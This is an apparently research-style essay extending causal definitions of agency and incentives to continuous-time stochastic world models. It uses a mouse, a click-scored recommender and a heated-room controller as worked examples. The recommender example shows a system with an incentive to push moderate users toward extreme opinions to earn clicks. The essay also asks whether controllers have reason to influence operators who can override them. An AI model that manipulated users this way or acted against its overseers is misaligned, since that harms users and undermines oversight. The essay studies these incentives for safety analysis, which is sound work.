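# Causal definitions of agency and influence in continuous-time world models

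## Causal graphs, decisions and processes in continuous time

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some researchers in the field try to define which systems are agents, as opposed to tools or mere mechanisms, and what an agent has reason to influence in order to reach its goal. One family of definitions uses causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the standard examples, an agent makes a choice, which affects the world, and the outcome determines a score.

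Many of the quantities that machines control, such as the temperature of a building or the value of a portfolio, change continuously, and a controller can correct them continuously. Engineers describe such a process with a differential equation, which gives its rate of change at each moment. How far the causal definitions apply to these processes is largely an open question.

### A causal model with three variables

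*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example in which a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

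A structural causal model (SCM) of this scene has one equation for each of three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. Each equation determines its variable from that variable's direct causes and from noise, which is randomness from outside the model. Position equals choice unless the mouse slips. Reward equals 1 if the position matches the location of the cheese. The slip and the cheese's location are noise. The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, which gives choice → position → reward. There is no arrow from choice to reward because the choice affects the reward only through the mouse's position.

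An intervention replaces the equation of one variable, for example with a fixed value, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose someone picks the mouse up and sets it down on the right. Its position no longer depends on its choice or on the ice, so the intervention removes the arrow from choice to position. The equation for reward still holds, so the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.9. Intervening differs from observing. If the mouse chooses its direction by tossing a coin and an observer then finds it on the right, the probability that it chose right is 0.75. If the observer put it there, the probability stays at 0.5, because its position is no evidence about its choice.

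The mouse is not yet an agent in this model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) turns a causal model into a decision problem by leaving one variable, the decision, without an equation. A policy supplies the missing equation as a function from what the agent can observe, plus noise if the agent randomises, to a choice. The utility is the variable whose expected value the agent tries to maximise. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that labels these variables as decision and utility, and all others as chance variables. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just a probability of going right. Going right earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 on average and going left earns 0.30, so the best policy always goes right.

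Everitt and colleagues use these parts to define an agent's incentives to influence a variable or to react to it. Kenton and colleagues use them to build a test for agency, based on whether a system's policy would change if its actions had different consequences. Both rely on the order of the variables, in which the choice is worked out first, then the position, then the reward, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

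### Drift, diffusion and history

Now take a room whose temperature is X degrees above its target. If nobody touches the heating, the room loses the excess at a rate proportional to the excess:

dX/dt = −X

with time in hours. This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the rate of change of X from its present value. A room one degree too warm cools at one degree per hour at first, and at half a degree per hour once the excess has fallen to half a degree. The solution is the path X(t) = X(0)e^(−t), on which the excess halves about every 42 minutes.

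Real rooms also have doors, draughts and visitors. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds a continuous random disturbance:

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW

The function f is the drift, the average rate of change. The function g is the diffusion, which sets the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over any h hours is normally distributed with mean zero and variance h, independent of everything before. With f(X) = −X and g = 1, a room one degree too warm cools on average by 1/60 of a degree in the next minute, while the noise typically moves its temperature up or down by about 0.13 of a degree. The noise has a larger effect than the drift over short periods because its typical size shrinks only with the square root of the time, while the drift's effect shrinks in proportion to the time. Over long periods the drift matters more, because it always pulls toward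 the target while the disturbances partly cancel.

Each run of the noise produces its own temperature path, called a solution path. These paths are too jagged to have a slope at any instant, so the left side of the equation is dX, a small change, rather than dX/dt. Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, require a solution to be "adapted", meaning that its value at time t may depend only on the history at t, the record of everything that has happened up to then. A controller has the same limit, so its policy may use all the temperatures so far but none of the noise still to come.

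A continuous-time world model is a set of such equations that predicts how an environment will develop under different actions. An analyst can write one down, and Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* describes a team doing this for a class of stochastic models, with a theory analogous to that of SDEs. ARIA, a British research agency, funds the team and wants proofs that a controller joined to a world model meets its specification.

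A machine can also learn the equations. In *Neural ODE and SDE Models for Adaptation and Planning*, Han, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to compute the drift and diffusion from the state and action. Their planner simulates many possible futures in the learned model, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats this from the new state. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) leave out the noise and learn an ODE from camera images and recorded actions. Their model, with only about 300,000 parameters, was good enough to swing up a pendulum and guide a two-jointed arm to a target, but not to balance a pole on a moving cart.

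*Towards Continuous-time Causal Foundation Models*, by Thumm, Wiedemann and Chen, proposes a criterion for continuous-time models, which is that the probabilities of the paths must not depend on when anyone observes them. A model that contains a differential equation can still fail this criterion if it advances the equation by one crude step per observation. For a room that starts one degree too warm, with no heater running, a single one-hour step gives an average excess of 0 after an hour and two half-hour steps give 0.25, while the exact solution is 0.37. *Infinitesimal Operator World Models* (2025) avoids this problem at the modelling stage. The machine learns the generator, which gives the expected rate of change of any function of the state, and a time step enters only later, when a computer has to solve for the best action.

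### The heated room

The heated room is an invented example, small enough to solve by hand. X is the temperature minus the target. U is the heater setting, measured from the setting that would keep the room on target on average, so a negative U means less heat than usual. The temperature follows

dX = (−aX + bU) dt + σ dW

where a is the rate at which the room loses a deviation, b is the strength of the heater and σ is the size of the disturbances. Let all three equal 1, with time in hours and temperature in degrees. The drift is then −X + U.

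The equation is what Boeken and Mooij call a causal SDE, meaning that the quantities on the right directly cause the one on the left. Solving it for the heater setting U would leave the same paths as solutions, but the rearranged equation would put the temperature's changes among the causes of the heater setting and would wrongly predict what happens when a person turns the dial.

The controller sees X exactly and without delay, and it can set U at every instant. It pays a running cost of X² + U²/3 per hour, the first term for discomfort and the second for effort, and it tries to keep the long-run average cost low. Utility is minus the cost. To find the best policy, write λ for the lowest achievable average cost per hour, and V(x) for the value function: the extra cost still to come, under the best control, for a room that starts at x instead of on target. (Adding a constant to V changes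 nothing.) At each instant the cost in excess of λ and the expected change in V must cancel, which gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

0 = min over u of [ x² + u²/3 − λ + V′(x)(−x + u) + ½V″(x) ]

The term with V′ is the change in V due to drift, and the last term comes from the noise. On average, small disturbances up and down cancel out where V is straight but raise V where it curves upward.

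Try V(x) = px² plus a constant, so that V′ = 2px and V″ = 2p. The part of the bracket that depends on u is u²/3 + 2pxu, and it is smallest at u = −3px. Putting this back gives

0 = (1 − 2p − 3p²)x² + p − λ

This has to hold for every x, so 3p² + 2p − 1 = 0 and λ = p. The roots are p = 1/3 and p = −1. We reject p = −1 because it gives the rule U = 3X, which heats a room that is already too warm and drives it further from the target. With p = 1/3, the value function is X²/3 plus a constant, the best controller is U = −X, and the average cost is 1/3 per hour.

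A University of Twente course text on optimal control treats the same kind of problem without noise. For these numbers, its algebraic Riccati equation gives the same p and the same rule, so the noise raises the expected cost but doesn't change the policy. Guessing the form of V doesn't undermine the result either. Tedrake (2009) argues in lecture notes for an MIT course that once a value function satisfies the HJB equation with the minimising rule, that rule is optimal, so no nonlinear controller does better in this room.

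With U = −X, the room follows dX = −2X dt + dW. The closed-loop rate, at which the room and controller together remove a deviation, is 2 per hour, compared with 1 for the room alone, so a deviation now halves in about 21 minutes. The variance v of the temperature obeys dv/dt = −4v + 1 and settles at 1/4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of half a degree. Without control, the variance settles at 1/2.

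We can check the solution without the HJB equation by trying every rule of the form U = −kX. The variance is then 1/(2(1 + k)) and the average cost is (1 + k²/3)/(2(1 + k)). The cost is 1/2 for k = 0, 1/3 for k = 1, about 0.39 for k = 2 and 1/2 for k = 3. The controller with k = 3 has half the temperature variance of the best controller, k = 1, but uses so much control effort that its average cost is the same as with no control.

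### A controller with no moment of decision

Companies and researchers already build controllers of this general type. *Differential Predictive Control of Residential Building HVACs* (2024) uses a learned ODE to predict a home's indoor temperature from the weather and the state of its heating and cooling. In August 2026 Trane Technologies, which makes such equipment, announced a controller that uses a learned ODE to search for good plans, such as warming a building before the hours when electricity is expensive. The company reported energy savings of up to 19% in early tests and called the work exploratory. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes AI agents that run on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. The platform has an autonomous mode, but Honeywell has not switched it on, and its chief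 technology officer expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three years.

Whoever makes that decision would like to know whether the controller has reason to influence only the temperature, or also the occupants who choose the target or the operators who can override a setting.

*Causal Interpretation of Stochastic Differential Equations* (Sokol and Hansen, 2013) discusses an investor who keeps a fraction α of total wealth V in a risky asset and the rest at a fixed interest rate r. Wealth then follows dV = (r + α(μ − r))V dt + ασV dW, where μ is the asset's expected return and σ its volatility. The choice of α affects both the drift and the diffusion. The equation assumes that the investor's choices do not affect W, the noise in the market. This is reasonable for a small investor, but a large one moves prices, and the model then leaves out part of the investor's influence.

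A thermostat is also a familiar test case for agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's examples of a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat regulating a room, in search of a principle that could settle whether either has agency. The causal definitions offer one, but they assume separate moments of decision, like the mouse's single move, and the heated room has none. The temperature X and the heater setting U continuously affect each other. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, show that two variables can cause each other only if at least one of them covers several points in time. Here, X and U each cover a continuum of points. Treating the setting at each instant as a separate decision does not help much, because there would be infinitely many decisions, none would have a next one, and changing the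 setting at a single instant would not change the temperature.

Real controllers run on computers, which act in ticks, so the discrete definitions could be applied tick by tick, but the length of a tick is an engineer's choice. Schmidt and colleagues, for instance, hold each action constant within a sampling interval, and their model can run at one rate in training and another in use. Some work in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy from rewards, starts from continuous time instead. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) begins with an SDE for the agent's state, with noise from both the policy and the environment. Boeken and Mooij treat discrete-time models as projections of an underlying continuous system and warn that the projection can distort both the apparent causal structure and the estimated effects. If going from one-minute to one-second ticks changed the verdict on whether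 the room's controller is an agent, or on what it has reason to influence, the verdict would partly depend on the engineer's choice of tick length. To apply to the room, a definition must either work on whole paths or give answers that converge as the ticks get shorter.

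## What the discrete definitions say and what they assume

*Agent Incentives* includes an example of a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and is scored by clicks. The posts may also change the user's opinions. The diagram has five variables: the user's original opinion H₁, the system's model M of that opinion, the chosen post D, the user's opinion H₂ after seeing the post, and the clicks U. The arrows H₁ → M → D mean that the system chooses the post based only on its model of the user. The new opinion depends on the old one and on the post (H₁ → H₂ and D → H₂), and the clicks depend on the new opinion and on the post (H₂ → U and D → U).

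To compute incentives we need equations as well as arrows, so here are some invented ones. Half the users start out moderate, half start out extreme, and the model M is always right. A post is either calm or heated. A calm post changes nobody's opinion, while a heated post makes a moderate user extreme with probability 0.5. Extreme users stay extreme. The probability of a click depends on the post and on the opinion the user ends up with:

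| Opinion after seeing the post | Calm post | Heated post |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Extreme | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For a user who starts out extreme, the heated post is better. For a user who starts out moderate, the heated post gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 clicks on average and the calm post gets 0.4. The optimal policy therefore shows everyone heated posts and gets 0.625 clicks per user.

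### Incentives to control and to respond

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing X's equation along with its own policy:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

Here π is the policy, g replaces the equation for X, and U_g is the resulting utility. If the recommender could make every user's final opinion extreme, it would get 0.8 clicks per user instead of 0.625, so H₂ has positive value of control. H₁ does too, because a population that started out extreme would also yield 0.8.

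A graph allows X to have positive value of control exactly when a directed path leads from X to the utility once every arrow into the decision from an unhelpful observation has been removed. In a blog post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a man who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has come. The newspaper gives him no information about the grass, so the arrow from it to his decision is removed. No path then leads from the newspaper to the grass, so he has no use for controlling whether it comes.

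He would also like to control the weather, which he cannot do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticised an earlier definition of incentives on these grounds. Under that definition, a chess program has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if it has no way to bring the resignation about. They proposed a narrower notion, now called an instrumental control incentive. The agent has one over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some set of observations pa that occurs with positive probability, and some alternative decision d, for which

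E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

X_d is the value X would have taken under decision d. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes that value but everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. Statisticians call this change in utility a natural indirect effect.

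For a moderate user, the optimal policy shows a heated post, which earns 0.45. If the user saw the heated post but their final opinion were what it would have been after a calm one, they would stay moderate and click with probability 0.1. Because this differs from 0.45, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the final opinion, H₂. It has none over the initial opinion, H₁, because the post cannot change it. The graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive over X is a directed path from the decision to the utility that passes through X.

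In this example, the incentive also explains the behaviour. If opinions could not shift, a heated post would earn only 0.1 from a moderate user, so the system would show the calm post.

A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from the world to the decision. The agent has a response incentive to X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X changes the decision for some setting ε of the noise:

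D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

The subscript x marks the decision made after someone has set X to x. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the question is whether the agent's existing rule reacts to X. Designers want some of these incentives, such as responding to a shutdown command, and want to avoid others, such as responding to a job applicant's gender. Such an incentive can exist only if the graph has a directed path from X to an observation that is useful for the decision, and another from the decision to the utility.

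The recommender's graph meets this condition for both M and H₁, yet with the numbers above there is no response incentive, because the optimal policy shows everyone a heated post regardless of the model of the user. Suppose instead that a heated post makes a moderate user extreme with probability 0.25 rather than 0.5. It then earns 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 from a moderate user, less than the 0.4 a calm post earns. The optimal policy now depends on M, so there is a response incentive even though the arrows are the same. A graph that fails a graphical criterion therefore rules out the incentive for all equations with those arrows, but a graph that passes shows only that some of those equations produce it.

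With the lower probability, the system leaves moderate users moderate, but it still has an instrumental control incentive over H₂. The calm post earns 0.4, but it would earn 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35 if the user's opinion had shifted as it would after a heated post. The definition requires only that the two values differ (≠), so it covers a reason to keep a variable as it is as well as a reason to change it, and it doesn't give the direction or size of the difference. Everitt and colleagues say in their post that the graphical analysis gives only yes-or-no answers, and they leave the degree of influence to future work.

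These definitions apply to a single decision. When an agent acts repeatedly, an analyst can look at one decision at a time and treat the policies for the others as fixed, or treat the whole policy as one large decision. Both approaches have drawbacks, according to the same post. The first holds the other policies fixed, though they would often adapt to the hypothetical changes used in the definitions. The second works only with a single agent, and it no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to.

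*MONA* (2025) analyses incentives one action at a time. It studies a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, but not for what happens later. By the path criterion, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive over the resulting state, every later state and all the rewards that follow. An agent trained with the new method has this incentive only over the resulting state and the two rewards for that action. For the heated room, this approach would mean analysing one tick at a time rather than the whole policy, which would be a rule such as U = −X.

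### When the arrows leave something out

As a remedy, *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, computed from M and the post, instead of actual clicks. This removes the arrow H₂ → U, so no path from the decision to the utility passes through H₂, and the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive over the new opinion. If the predictions assume that opinions stay as they were, the reward for a moderate user is 0.4 with a calm post and 0.1 with a heated one, so the system shows the calm one.

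Kenton and colleagues object that the conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose a model learned them from past clicks, as is common. With the original shift probability of 0.5, moderate users who saw heated posts clicked 45% of the time, because half of them had become extreme. The learned prediction is therefore 0.45, and the system goes back to heated posts. If the shift probability had been 0.25, the prediction would have been 0.275 and the system would have chosen calm posts. The system's policy depends on how posts change opinions, although no path from the decision to the utility runs through H₂.

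*Agent Incentives* had already acknowledged that influence diagrams cannot easily represent causal relationships that change. Kenton and colleagues address this by pairing each ordinary variable, which they call object-level, with a mechanism variable that represents the rule by which its causes produce it. In the recommender, the mechanism for clicks is the prediction formula, and an arrow runs to it from the mechanism for H₂. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria for incentives are reliable only when no arrows lead into any mechanism except the decision rules.

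### The mouse as an experiment

In the mouse example, the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the probability p = 0.75 that it reaches the square it chose, and the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. The last two can be changed by an experimenter who melts the ice or moves the cheese. Going right earns pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average and going left earns the rest of 1, which gives:

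| p | q | Going right | Going left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A mouse that knows about the changes and wants the cheese will switch direction whenever this changes sign. So the mechanised causal graph, which includes the mechanism variables, has arrows from p and q to the decision rule. A small change may not affect the mouse's direction. Changing p to 0.6 reduces the advantage from 0.4 to 0.16, and the mouse still goes right.

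The test for agency requires the mouse to know about a change before it settles on a rule. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of the same game played many times by a mouse that learns from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as picking the mouse up and putting it on the right, happens in one round after the learning is over. The test for agency uses interventions on mechanisms, while response incentives use interventions on object-level variables. A thermostat that switches the heating on when someone opens a window responds without changing its rule.

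Two arrows into the decision rule do not yet tell us whether the mouse cares about its position or about the cheese. To separate them, the experimenter cuts the effects of one variable on the next by a structural mechanism intervention. This is a change m to the mechanism of a variable V after which V no longer depends on its object-level causes:

Pr(V | causes of V, do(m)) = Pr(V | do(m))

If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese with probability 0.9 wherever it stands, the reward no longer depends on position and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. It had adapted to p only to get the cheese. The mouse's adaptation to q passes the same check automatically, because the reward has no effects to cut.

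The experimenter also cuts the effect of the mouse's choice, for example by placing the mouse on the right whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese still changes what the mouse earns, but not what it should choose, so its decision rule stops responding to q. The arrow from q to the decision rule is therefore a terminal edge. In general, an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W's effects on other variables are cut, but stops responding when V's own effects are cut. The first condition tests whether W matters for its own sake, and the second tests whether V's behaviour adapts for the sake of its consequences.

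The detection algorithm puts these steps together:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the probabilities of the other change. If they do, draw an arrow.
2. Use structural mechanism interventions to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

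For the mouse, the algorithm labels the choice a decision, the reward a utility and the position a chance variable. The mouse does not have to be identified in advance. However, the algorithm requires many experiments. Even if each of the mouse's six variables had only two values, each pair would require trying 16 settings of the other four, and this number doubles with every variable added. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist.

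### The thermostat and its designers

The experiments distinguish an agent from something that merely happens to have a good effect. A rock of the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it will not adapt if someone widens the pipe. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

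What counts as an agent therefore depends heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary. In the comments on a post about Kenton and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. An author answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as a thermostat does from its designers. The author hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without being remade, but had only half-developed ideas about how to do so.

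Another reader, Roman Leventov, objected that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. This objection seems too strong for the mouse example, because an experimenter can change the ice and the cheese. It is fair for a person's tastes, or for any rule we know only from the behaviour it produces.

### The conditions for a correct answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the true diagram under five assumptions:

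- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which the links run from decisions to the utilities they affect. No two agents share a group.
- Every agent maximises expected utility in every situation it may face, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always picks between them in the same fixed order, so that it never switches rules without a reason.
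- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
- The experimenter can set the mechanism of any variable to any deterministic function of its causes.

The first assumption excludes some important cases. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the algorithm reports one agent instead of two. It can also miss an agent, because it labels a decision a chance variable when that decision affects only another agent's utility.

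The second assumption is much stronger than requiring the agent to be fairly competent. A mouse that adapts to most changes but makes a mistake after one of them violates it. Kenton and colleagues need less than this if they only want to find a decision and can accept false positives. In that case, some intervention must change the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to it. The third assumption prevents arbitrary choices from being mistaken for adaptation. Once the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, left and right are equally good, and a mouse that chose between them arbitrarily could seem to be adapting to the cheese.

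The proof relies heavily on the last assumption. To show that the algorithm will find a given decision, Kenton and colleagues have the experimenter copy the decision's value along a path to the utility, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. The experimenter then inverts the last step, and the agent has to change its choice. In a simulation, the experimenter can do this by rewriting a few lines of code, but in a building it could require making a room's temperature jump to whatever number the heater's dial shows, which no change to the heater would achieve.

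The framework for both the incentive definitions and the agency test also requires finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. The heated room meets neither condition.

The object-level graph must also have no cycles. Kenton and colleagues allow cycles among mechanisms, because two agents may each adapt their rules to the other's, but the heated room's cycle is between ordinary variables, temperature and heater setting. More recent work keeps the restriction. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which asks when a group of agents amounts to a single agent, allows cyclic mechanisms but requires an acyclic object-level graph. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends influence models to problems that go on over time by repeating an acyclic model each period and using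 a discount variable to weight later payoffs. An agent can decide what to remember from one period to the next, which standard models of decisions under partial observation do not represent, but it still makes its decisions at fixed places in each period, and the heated room has no periods.

Finally, the experimenter measures the agent's rule after learning has converged, which Kenton and colleagues say would strictly take an infinite number of games. In a comment on their post, Leventov called it dangerous to assume convergence for agents that can reflect, because a person can change a policy mid-interaction in response to one event. The same problem arises with a heating controller that learns how strong the heater is while it heats the room, because its rule changes during the run in which the experimenter is trying to measure it.

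### Four tests for a continuous-time version

A definition can still be useful without some of these conditions. A continuous-time definition of an incentive or of agency should pass four tests.

The definitions above compare one decision with an alternative, and the first assumption is that this comparison has a finite, nonzero limit as the time step shrinks. In the room example, the decision lasts for one tick. If the comparison goes to zero or grows without bound as the ticks get shorter, we can learn nothing about the controller from its limit.

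A continuous-time definition should also avoid calling everything, or nothing, an agent or an incentive, a problem that can arise in discrete time too. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function, and observe that every variable then counts as an agent, because any behaviour is optimal under a constant utility. They therefore also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock, but not a mechanism that varies with its surroundings for no purpose, because a constant utility still makes each variation optimal. A continuous-time definition therefore also needs some restriction on the utility, or a check like the one for terminal edges.

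The result should not depend on the sampling grid, because the engineer chooses the length of a tick. It might, though, because a coarser grid merges variables. In the comments on the post, one member of Kenton's team expected that merging variables would not affect whether a model contains any agency, but had no results to show it. Merging can, however, change the number of agents. In the team's actor-critic example, one component chooses actions and the other scores them. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents and a coarser graph contains one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate.

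Lastly, an experiment of stated length should be able to check the definition. In a reply under the post by Kenton and colleagues, one of them says the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes informal arguments more precise. An experiment that is possible in principle is enough to settle what a word means, but an operator with a real controller needs to know how long to watch it, and that depends on the size of the change. Consider a mouse that has to learn from its own trials which way to go. With the original ice and cheese, going right has an advantage of 0.4, and the mouse needs about ten tries in each direction for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. With p = 0.51, the advantage is 0.016 and the mouse needs about 8,000 tries in each direction. An experimenter who stopped after a hundred could easily conclude that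 the mouse does not adapt.

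## Choosing what an intervention on a process means

An experimenter can put the mouse on the right by replacing one equation with one value. The heater setting U, however, has a value at every instant, so "set U to zero" could mean for a moment, for an hour or permanently. A person could also leave the controller running and raise its target. The incentive definitions and the agency test both compare a system with and without an intervention, so their results depend on which of these interventions is used.

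Suppose the room starts one degree too warm, X = 1. Under the controller U = −X, the mean excess falls as e^(−2t) and is 0.135 after an hour. If someone instead disconnects the controller for that hour and holds the heater at its usual setting, U = 0, the room loses its excess heat only through the walls, and the mean excess after an hour is e^(−1) = 0.368. Once the controller is running again, the gap between the two cases shrinks from 0.233 to 0.031 over the next hour.

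The room's equation gives the corresponding figures for other acts:

| Intervention, starting from X = 1 | Mean X after 1 hour | Mean X after 2 hours | Long-run mean X | Long-run mean U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold U at 0 for an hour, then release it | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold U at 0 for good | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| Push X up by 1 at the start | 0.271 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 |
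| Add a heat source of 1 degree per hour | 0.568 | 0.509 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Move the controller's target up by 1 | 0.568 | 0.509 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold X at 1 for good | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the target moves by s, the controller becomes U = −(X − s) and the drift becomes −2X + s, so the mean temperature settles at s/2. The temperature gets only halfway to the new target because the controller heats in proportion to the remaining gap, and at that point the heating balances the extra loss through the walls.

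### Paths, pushes and pulls

*From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) extends interventions from variables to processes in the most direct way. An intervention forces the variable to follow a chosen path for the whole period, as when a heater runs on a fixed timetable regardless of the temperature. Holding U at 0 throughout is the special case where the path is constant.

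*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) also allows interventions at a single instant or over an interval. In its example, the charge on a capacitor swings back and forth, and the capacitor breaks if the charge exceeds 6, which will happen just after time 4 without intervention. Grounding the capacitor at time 4 sets the charge to zero but leaves the current unchanged, and by the paper's equations the charge then swings to about 9.4. If the operators instead set the current to zero at time 4, even for an instant, the charge never rises above 5.7.

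A push of this kind works on the charge and on the current because each has an equation for its rate of change, so the circuit continues from the new value. The rule U = −X instead recomputes the heater setting at every instant, and changing the setting for only an instant adds no heat. An experimenter can therefore push X at a single instant, but has to hold U over an interval of time.

An intervention can also change the equations themselves. *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* (2021) distinguishes clamping a variable from changing a parameter of the system, such as the rate of a chemical reaction. Changing the controller from U = −X to U = −3X changes a parameter but keeps the same arrows, while setting U = 0 removes the arrow from temperature to heater.

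Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time*, point out that economists usually model an intervention as a momentary shock whose effect fades. They define two lasting interventions for discrete-time models. An additive intervention adds a constant to a variable's equation, like a permanent tax rise, and a forcing intervention adds a term that pulls the variable toward a target value. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, extends both to SDEs by changing the drift.

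The heat source in the table is an additive intervention. A forcing intervention that pulls the room toward X = 1 with strength F gives

dX = (−2X + F(1 − X)) dt + dW

The mean then settles at F/(F + 2) and the variance at 1/(2(F + 2)). Raising F from 2 to 198 moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.99 and reduces the variance from 0.125 to 0.0025. Beretta shows that, as F grows, the long-run distribution shrinks to a single point and the intervention becomes the same as holding the variable fixed. So holding X at 1 approximates the effect of a very powerful heating and cooling unit.

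### Replacing an equation in an SDE

Sokol and Hansen give a general definition that covers most rows of the table. To intervene on a variable, delete its equation and substitute a new rule wherever the variable appears in the other equations. The rule may be a constant or a function of the other variables. Setting U to ζ(X) in the room gives

dX = (−X + ζ(X)) dt + dW

Setting ζ(X) = 0 gives a room with the heater held at its usual setting. Setting ζ(X) = −X gives the controlled room, and ζ(X) = −(X − 1) moves the target from 0 to 1. Installing a policy is therefore an ordinary intervention.

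Sokol and Hansen justify the definition by starting from a model with ticks of length Δ, where each variable is computed from the values one tick earlier and the noise since then. This is an ordinary structural causal model without cycles, so an intervention has its standard meaning. They replace the chosen variable's equation at every tick and let Δ shrink to zero. If the coefficients and the new rule satisfy a smoothness condition (the Lipschitz condition, explained below), the paths converge to the solution of the SDE with the substituted rule. Intervening before or after taking this limit therefore gives the same result.

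With U held at 0, the room's mean after an hour is 0.3648 using one-minute ticks and 0.36783 using one-second ticks, while the exact value is 0.36788. Interventions of this kind therefore pass two of the tests for a continuous-time definition, because the effect has a finite limit and that limit does not depend on the engineer's choice of tick.

The definition can still give a wrong answer if someone has rewritten the equations. Sokol and Hansen show this with one variable that is simply a function of another, and the room's controller has the same form. Since U = −X, any change in U is minus the change in X, so a modeller could replace the controller's rule with

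dU = (X − U) dt − dW

The paths are the same as before, but if we hold X at 1, the rewritten equation becomes dU = (1 − U) dt − dW, and the heater setting fluctuates around +1. A real controller that reads a temperature one degree too high sets U to −1. The rewritten equation fails because it treats the noise in the temperature as if it reached the heater directly.

Boeken and Mooij avoid the rewriting because their equations let one variable depend on another at the same instant, so the controller's rule can stay as U = −X. A perfect intervention in their framework replaces a variable's whole equation with a fixed path, which may contain jumps. To change a parameter such as the target, an analyst must first make it a variable, for example by writing U = −(X − S), and then intervene on S. Their general conditions for a unique solution don't cover a same-instant rule inside a feedback loop,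 but for the room, substituting the rule gives dX = −2X dt + dW, which has exactly one solution from each starting point.

Sokol and Hansen prove that, for Brownian noise and some related kinds, the generator, which gives expected rates of change, determines the distribution of outcomes after every intervention they define. This result would make some experiments unnecessary. For example, they hope to predict what happens to a yeast cell when a biologist switches off one of its 5,361 genes, using only data on unmodified cells. The prediction holds only if the equations are causal, which the data cannot establish.

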